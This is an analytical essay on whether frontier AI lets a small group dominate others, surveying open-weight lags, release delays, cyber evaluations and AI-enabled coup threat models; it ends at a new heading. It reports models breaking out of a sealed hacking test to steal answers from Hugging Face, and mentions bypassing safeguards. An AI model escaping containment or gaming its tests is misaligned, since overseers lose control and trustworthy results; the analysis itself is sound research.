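# Could a small group with the best AI dominate everyone else when the public gets similar AI months later?

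## The claim, and the steps between a new model and public use

An AI company usually has a new model working for weeks or months before anyone outside can use it. Competitors then catch up, and some of them publish models of similar ability that anyone can download. Some people conclude that no small group could use AI to dominate everyone else for long, because everyone else would soon have much the same AI. If they are right, the spread of AI protects the public against tyranny, and governments weaken that protection when they restrict downloadable models. Otherwise, a small group with a lead of a few months might be able to take power and keep it.

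### Models, weights and benchmarks

An AI model is a program that takes in text, code or images and produces a reply or a series of actions. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers that set how the model prioritises different parts of its input (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

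Training sets the model's weights. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, describes how it trained one model in its *System Card* (2026). The model first learned from internet text, other datasets and text written by other models, and further rounds of training then turned it into an assistant. Running the finished model is called inference. The developer pays the huge cost of training before the model can do anything. Inference costs far less per answer, but somebody has to pay for it every time.

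The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and outsiders use the model through the developer's service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and change them. Özcan and colleagues avoid the term "open-source" for these models because many are released without the training data or the full code. They add that developers cannot recall weights once they are public, and that users can cheaply retrain a model to remove its safeguards. However, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that people who have the weights can use the model but cannot push it past the frontier, the level of the most capable existing models.

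People compare models with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. How close two models look depends a good deal on the benchmark. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 88.8 for OpenAI's closed model Sol. But on a benchmark of professional knowledge work, Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players, so it would be expected to win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Most of these results come from the vendors' own tests.

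### The argument

The argument runs as follows.

1. Within months of an elite getting a new AI model, the public gets one about as capable.
2. People whose AI is a few months behind hold power comparable to that of people with the newest.
3. So no group keeps an advantage long enough to subdue the rest.

The conclusion also assumes that subduing everyone else takes longer than the lead lasts, and that a group loses whatever it gained during its lead once others catch up. But a group that took control of an army two months into a four-month lead would not have to give it back when the lead ended.

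The technology writer Ramez Naam states the view most clearly in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, arguing that open-weight models are "perhaps three months behind", so no one person, corporation or nation will dominate AI. David Sacks, White House special adviser for AI and crypto (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025), argued in an August 2025 post that the leading models were clustering at similar levels and that this avoids centralised control. The post also quotes the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expects "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions". The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted it with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). In related academic work, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) suggests that access may even out, although the best models now often need several expensive processors to run.

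Sacks relies mainly on rivalry among five American companies, while Naam relies mainly on models that anyone, anywhere can download. The difference matters because five well-matched companies may keep one another in check and still leave ordinary citizens with little means of countering any of them. As evidence of rivalry, Naam notes that the top place on AI benchmarks changed hands 14 times among four companies in twelve months, but such a ranking covers only the models that companies have chosen to show.

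Among those who reject the argument, Anton Leicht writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the effects of "a permanent two-month lag could quickly compound" for countries without frontier AI. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells closed models, and three years is several times the delay Naam has in mind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) directly challenges the assumption about time, arguing that countries or companies at the frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance.

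Each part of the claim requires different evidence to settle. Testing the premise that the public gets similar AI months later requires dates and scores, including when a developer first had a model working. Some of the scores should come from tasks that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

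Scores can't show whether a few months' delay leaves people with comparable power, because power depends on how people fare against each other. Contests would provide better evidence, such as whether a bank defending itself with last spring's model can keep out attackers who have this autumn's. Leicht argues that in hacking, financial trading and similar rivalries, there may be no level of AI that is good enough regardless of what the opponent has. Testing the assumption about time requires different evidence, mostly historical, on how fast seizures of power have succeeded and how often the winners kept what they took.

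### One model's route to the public

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of 2026, shows how many separate delays hide inside the phrase "the public gets it months later".

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Six weeks later, on April 7, Anthropic announced the model and let a limited set of partners that maintain important software use it only for defensive security work. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic decided against a general release. According to Leicht, the first list of partners included no firm or government outside the United States.

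The public never got Mythos Preview but did get a related model, Fable 5. Anthropic explains that it built a new model after Mythos Preview and released it in two forms. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and went to a small number of trusted partners, while Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for general use. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the two are identical except that Fable 5 does not respond to requests about security, biology, chemistry or distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

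The release delay is the time between a developer having a working model and the public being able to use it. Fable 5, which was out by July, ended that delay for writing and ordinary programming, but not for hacking, because the public version refuses hacking requests. The release delay for a model like this therefore depends on which ability is being measured.

They also have to say which public they mean. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) gives OpenAI's count of more than 50 million paying subscribers among ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen. Even fewer people use the tools that let a model work on long tasks by itself. People outside the US also can't be sure of keeping their access. Leicht recounts that the US government, in a dispute with Anthropic, used export controls that effectively cut off global access to Fable 5.

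The next step is the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. In July, Moonshot's own tests placed Kimi K3 behind Fable 5. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went on sale through Moonshot's service on October 23, with the weights to follow by November 4. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, against 53 for Fable 5.1, a later version of Anthropic's public model. The time from the first internal use of Mythos Preview to a downloadable model that outscored the public model in the same family was therefore 253 days, a little over eight months. The usual count is shorter because it starts later, when a closed model's score appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December.

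Neither figure shows that Moonshot had matched Mythos. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scored the public version of Fable 5, with its restrictions, so a tie with Fable doesn't show how K3.1 Pro compares with the partners' version at breaking into computers. By October Anthropic was also selling a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

The last step is running frontier-level AI on a home computer, which most people are far from being able to do. The consumer-hardware lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and a model that runs on one home graphics card matching it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "3T-class", meaning it has about three trillion weights. Even heavily compressed to half a byte per weight, it would take up 1.5 terabytes, while a good home graphics card has a few tens of gigabytes of memory. In September,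 Mozilla found that the best model able to run on a single processor scored 23 points below the top model, and the best able to run on a single server scored ten points below.

Hobbyists do find ways around the limit. Willison passed on a report of Kimi K2.5, an older model with a trillion weights, running on a laptop with 96 gigabytes of memory. The laptop fetches only the weights each step needs from its disk, but reading from a disk is slow. People can also rent a server, so an open-weight release reaches companies, universities and well-funded campaign groups long before it reaches households.

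### Who the small group might be

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists the people most likely to seize power with AI: leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The delays affect them differently. Company leaders have access to a model from its first day. With Mythos Preview, that put them six weeks ahead of even the selected partners. A head of state can get access without building a model, because a government can demand it. Leicht describes a 2026 US executive order that gives the government exclusive use of frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Military officials command weapons and troops, which the public would not gain from a model however soon it was released.

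The group need not be tiny. Leicht is concerned about the firms and agencies of a country that builds frontier AI, as opposed to the 193 countries with no frontier developer. Amodei worries about both governments and companies, and cites the East India Company as a firm that became somewhat like a state.

### Influence, seizure of power and lasting rule

People who argue about whether AI could let a few "dominate" the rest often mean different outcomes by that word, and the spread of AI affects each one differently.

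The mildest form of dominance is greater influence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes it as a concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own powerful AI or have access to it. Nobody has to break a law or even intend the result. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a government could come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations, which would shift political power to whoever controls the systems. Downloadable models help most against this form of dominance, because a provider has less power over customers who can leave. Astral Codex Ten describes this as the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". An industry letter on Microsoft's website (2026) also makes the case for downloadable models, warning that closed models leave critical technology with a few providers.

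An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate takeover by a few people who rely on AI to do what human supporters used to do. Amodei fears a "surprise seizure of power" that could happen very quickly or in secret. Most coups succeed or fail within days, so a three-month lead, though short for a business, gives plotters plenty of time if the AI is capable enough and they can put it to use. Releasing the same model to the public the next quarter would then affect only what happens after the coup.

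Keeping power is a further step that a coup does not guarantee. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on AI's potential to create "infinitely stable dictatorships". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. The essay *against the permanent underclass* gives the example of Rome's senators, who reduced free citizens to dependants, then largely disappeared as a ruling class when the soldiers who had enforced the arrangement displaced them.

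According to the same essay, a small group that won control through AI would immediately try to shut down all other AI development. That possibility weakens the premise that the public gets similar AI months later, because every estimate of how quickly followers catch up comes from a period when nobody was stopping them.

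## How many months freely available models trail the best released ones

An open-weight model's lag is the number of days between the general release of the first closed model that scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights, using the open model's score on the day its weights came out. Raschka measured this lag for the main open-weight releases since May 2024, using an Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on one scale. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach the same level.

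On December 3, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so each model's lag is smallest on its release day. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1, and 177 days behind by December 3. Among older releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, Kimi K3 was 95, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

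The 93-day lag measures how long ago closed models reached the 337 that K3.1 Pro scored on December 3. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody yet knows how long open models will take to reach that. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the same warning about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In June it scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. Anyone worried about a small group with the newest AI needs to know how long the public will wait for AI that capable, and past lags may be a poor guide to that when closed models have just made a large jump.

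### Averages and trends

The research group Epoch AI averages the lag over time, so its estimate doesn't depend on the choice of a single day. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best released models by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it put the average at four months and 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

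The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule for what counts as catching up. An ECI score is uncertain because it depends on which benchmarks a model has results for, so Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores of the two models being compared. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with a plausible range of 148 to 159, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, with a range of 151 to 161. K2.6's best estimate is lower, but the ranges overlap so much that it would probably count as having caught up.

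If Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months. That stricter rule is close to the one Raschka uses, so six months is the fairer number to compare with the 64 and 93 days.

Other tests of general ability give similar or longer lags. The research group METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take humans. Using METR's data, Mozilla found that open models were about 4.4 months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

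Whether the lag is shrinking is disputed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to pass the first leading closed model of each. In the second era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, it took 8.5 months. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. The paper concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era, and that the gap opens again whenever a leading company finds a new way to make models more capable. But three eras are very few data points for a trend, and GLM-5.2's six months is well over half of the second era's 8.5.

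The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the opposite trend. Its gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since.

Much of this disagreement comes from how each study treats DeepSeek-R1, which came out 130 days after o1-preview. The 17-benchmark analysis sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long open models take to cross each one after closed models do. R1 crossed several of the thresholds that o1-preview had crossed, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. But on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score, R1 was still 12.1 points below o1-preview, so they counted until an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, which gives a lag of 8.5 months. The lag has since grown if it started at 4.3 months, but shrunk if it started at 8.5.

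Extending a trend line from a single index is even riskier. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) showed that the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index would reach zero on 3 December 2026 if the trend continued. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka's count for the best open model was 93 days.

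### Tests of hacking ability

Government institutes have tested open models most closely on hacking, because the lag is the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can download a comparable model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two candidates for best open-weight hacking model at the time. The results are in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

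The first part used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, breaking a cipher, or working out what a piece of software does without seeing its source code. AISI sorted them by the person who could typically solve them:

- 18 tasks for someone with a technical background but little security experience
- 25 for an apprentice with one to three years in security
- 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years
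- 8 for an expert with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's experts built simulated computer networks with security weaknesses. One, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11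 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

AISI concludes from the two parts together that open models trail by four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

AISI gives less weight to the network results, because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. When a model stalls, it may have too little hacking skill or be unable to follow a long plan, and AISI can't tell which from the results. The networks also lack human defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that gets through one might still fail against a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

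The study's timing matters more than any of this. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 and earlier, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has measured, in April. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

The open models were much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. At those prices, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. A full attempt at a simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

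The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and that its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found V4-Pro eight months behind overall. AISI found it five months behind on narrow hacking tasks.

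A model with a good general score isn't necessarily good at hacking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest closed models at hacking.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, gave the first good evidence on whether open models would repeat the April jump. Z.ai announced it on August 14 but held back the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It published them two weeks later, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete, working attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. The weights came out 143 days, or a little under five months, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

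Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which gains if people see open models as dangerous. But Z.ai's own results are consistent with their findings. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, though in a different set-up.

A broader comparison gives a longer lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) placed GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The estimate uses a hacking version of the ECI, which Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test writing attacks. The longer lag is compatible with the Anthropic finding, because a model can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but less reliably.

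### Why private tests show a longer lag

The 17-benchmark analysis used nine benchmarks with public questions and eight whose owners keep at least some questions private. Freely available models lagged by eight to ten months on the private benchmarks, nearly twice the four to six months on the public ones.

The most likely reason is that developers prepare for tests they can see. Public questions and answers spread across the internet and can end up in a model's training data unless someone filters them out. A developer can also build practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark, which raises a model's score more than its general ability. All developers have reasons to do this, but the analysts suspect that makers of open models do it more. Closed developers have more business customers, so they learn more from real use and depend less on benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the same explanation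 as one reason its four-month estimate may be too short.

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on public and private tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, within six points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private benchmark CAISI wrote in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. The two benchmarks involve different tasks, so the larger gap on PortBench may not be entirely due to its being private.

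Developers also choose which results to publish. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 roughly level with the best American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but behind them on a set of benchmarks that CAISI had committed to before testing.

Some of the extra lag on private tests may be measurement error. To keep their questions secret, test owners often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, rather than through the developer's own service. Those companies sometimes run a model badly, which lowers its score. Closed developers have also had access to some "private" tests. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. If such access helped closed models, it would make the lag look longer than it is. The analysts left most judgements about which comparisons were fair to an AI model, Claude Opus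 4.7, and overruled it in some cases.

Even so, the lag on unfamiliar work is probably closer to eight to ten months than four to six. The analysts suspect that the lag in everyday use is longer still, though they call this speculation. Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues say Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their combined benchmark, but they still prefer Fable for their own daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it.

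Benchmarks also stop being useful for comparing models once most models score near the maximum. On the three mathematics contests in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, nearly every model scored above 95%, so the lag would look like zero even if the best model were far better at mathematics than its rivals.

### Models that run on a home computer

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a model running on one top gaming graphics card, which cost under $2,500, could match the best AI of six to twelve months earlier. It compared models on four measures, including two multiple-choice exams and a ranking in which people choose the better of two chatbot answers. It cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

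There seems to be no newer estimate of the lag in months, but there are signs that it has grown. Epoch AI's estimate used Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, nearly seven times as much. The developer Ahmad Osman expects a more efficient model to match GLM-5.2 on a single RTX 5090 in late 2027 (AI Engineer, 2026). CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as a closed model from December 2025, so on this forecast households would be about two years behind the frontier. Osman calls the forecast conservative, so the wait could be shorter.

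### How far apart the leading closed developers are

The best open model trails the leading closed model by more than the other top closed models do. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with an ECI score of 159.4, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155.1. The margins of error for these four overlap, so their order is uncertain. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6.

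The method for measuring the open-weight lag can also measure the lag between closed developers. Opus 4.7 came out on April 16, 56 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored slightly higher. Muse Spark came out on April 8, 62 days after two models that had scored slightly higher. Anthropic and Meta were therefore about two months behind the first company to reach their level, while open models were four to six months behind. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in this period, so a company that fell behind could soon catch up.

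This supports David Sacks's argument from rivalry, at least for models at the time of release. A company that tried to use a lead in general ability against the others would have had about two months to do so. But nearly all of these companies are American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (ranging from four to fourteen), and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

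Ramez Naam's figure of "perhaps three months" fits the best open model on a general index soon after its release. Most of the other estimates are longer:

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open models on one general index | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro); 177 days (Amazon Ergo) | How long open models will take to reach today's top score |
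| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average on the ECI since January 2023 | 3 months | Everything released since |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months; 6 under a stricter rule | Weaker results of open models on private tests |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task that models can complete | About 4.4 months | Work unlike METR's test tasks |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to pass the first leading closed models of the latest era | 4.8 and 6 months | Closed models that came out in the meantime |
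| 17-benchmark analysis, 2026 | Score thresholds on public and private tests | 4–6 months (public); 8–10 months (private) | Everyday work; faults at hosting companies |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months | Defended networks; the jump of April 2026 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on hacking and overall | 4 months (hacking); 6 months (overall) | Later open models |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on about fifteen hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months | Abilities other than hacking |
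| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that fit on one gaming graphics card | 6–12 months | Long tasks; the larger models of 2026 |

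## Models that exist but are not released to the public

Estimates of the open-weight lag leave out the release delay, the period when only the company's own staff have the model. The public's total wait should include this delay, because those staff are one of the small groups that people worry about. The release delay is harder to measure because companies seldom say when internal use began.

### How long companies keep new models to themselves

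The longest known delays are from before 2025. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, cites GPT-4, which OpenAI released about seven months after pretraining (the long first stage of training), and o1, which OpenAI kept secret for ten months. Redwood thinks companies now release models fairly soon after training and testing them, mainly because of competition. The leading companies are about two months apart, so one that held back a finished model for half a year would be selling a weaker product than its rivals.

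Companies don't release every model they build. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an internal research model could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5 to launch soon as OpenAI showcases major AI milestone*, OpenAI did not expect to release that model soon, and GPT-5, which was about to launch, would be weaker at mathematics.

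The known dates for 2026 are patchy:

| Model | Earliest known internal use | First outside users | General release | Release delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24 | April 7 | None, but the related Fable 5 came out on June 9 | 105 days, counting to Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | Unknown | Late June | July | At least a week |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 1 or earlier | September 3 | Within days of September 3 | At least 33 days |
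| Gemini 4 Carbon | Unknown | Late October | November 10 | At least two weeks |

Only Anthropic gave an exact starting date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only "weeks before launch" for Astra. The August date comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), which covered OpenAI's announcement that an internal version had produced new results on ten open problems. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI then slowed the release to add safety tests because the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems by itself.

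Astra may have been working before August. On July 16 Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, announced that an AI had attacked its systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models in a sealed environment when they broke out and stole the test's answers from Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. If the unreleased model was an early Astra, its release delay was at least seven weeks.

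The known delays for 2026 therefore range from one or two weeks to three and a half months, and all except Anthropic's are minimums. The length of a delay also depends on what counts as a working model. Anthropic's staff started with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one partners received in April. Counting from the end of pretraining, as Redwood does for GPT-4, would make the delays longer.

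Even inside a company, not everyone gets a new model at once. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI limited Astra's internal use before letting staff use it more widely for programming, but gives no dates. For a time, the group with the best AI was smaller than the company. Outside testers may get access even later. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal use, the answers included "before", "after" and "partial".

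### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million of free usage. Anthropic says its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. It published a system card, its standard safety report, for Mythos Preview, the first time it had done so for a model it was not putting on general sale.

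Some people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating how dangerous Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI checked by plotting models' scores on its hacking index against their dates. Scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line. That lead is a rough estimate, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. On the earlier trend, a model this good at hacking would have appeared around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

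The sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many hacking tests. Epoch AI found that this was because some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because many of the tests were so easy for both models that neither could score much higher. On newer and harder tests, the April version of Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at turning a known flaw into a working attack.

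It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Partners found far more of them after April, but they were also spending far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had reportedly run several AI scanners on their code before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The seven-month lead therefore applies mainly to writing attacks.

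Access widened slowly, and the US government influenced the process. Around 50 organisations had the model at first, including the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 more, the White House refused, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Some officials believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. They included David Sacks, who had argued that rivalry prevents centralised control of AI. According to one source cited in Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*, more users could hamper the government's own use of the model.

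By early June, about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). At least one group may have gained access without permission. The Week's *AI arms race* reports that Anthropic investigated how some users had reached Mythos Preview through one of its suppliers.

OpenAI had a model comparable to the early version of Mythos Preview in April, when it released GPT-5.5. By September 3, about five months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had clearly passed the April version. The evidence comes from the AI Security Institute's simulated networks. In April, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of them, "The Last Ones". The institute later built a better-protected network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra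 solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute tested these models with their hacking safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers could not expect the same results.

The public got most of Mythos Preview's abilities other than hacking on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5. When a filter detects a hacking request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Fable 5 does only about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Mythos 5, the version for partners, does slightly better than Mythos Preview.

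### Vetted customers and government permission

OpenAI and Google have also adopted vetted access, which gives approved customers a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public can't use. In the spring OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security professionals. In September it gave Astra to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme a few days before other customers got it. It kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement for its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

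Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders in late October and released it more widely two weeks later. Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google includes consumers among the new users in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). Consumers needed a subscription that starts at $100 a month in the US (Keverenge, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, 2026).

Defenders got Carbon shortly before it was released to everyone who could pay. The restrictions on Mythos 5 and the strongest form of Astra have no announced end, so the delay before the public gets their hacking capabilities is still growing.

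A government can also take away a model that the public already has. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department banned Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to foreign nationals inside the United States. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), another company had said it could bypass Mythos's safeguards, and officials had already tried and failed to get the release paused. One official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its defences.

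To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off all its customers, including Americans. The ban also covered the company's many foreign employees, as Albergotti (2026) points out in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. Its terms still allowed American employees to use the models.

The government then restored access in the same order Anthropic had first granted it. On June 26 it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The public got Fable 5 back on July 1, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 was available for about three of the first 22 days after its release.

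OpenAI avoided a similar ban by agreeing to limits in advance. At the government's request, it first gave GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI released the model to the public in July, according to the date in Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.

In both cases officials decided who could use a private company's model, although the executive order on testing new models was voluntary and was designed to avoid a licensing system. A head of state who wanted sole use of a model for a few weeks would not need a new power. An order restricting access could not take back an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

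### Mathematics by unreleased models

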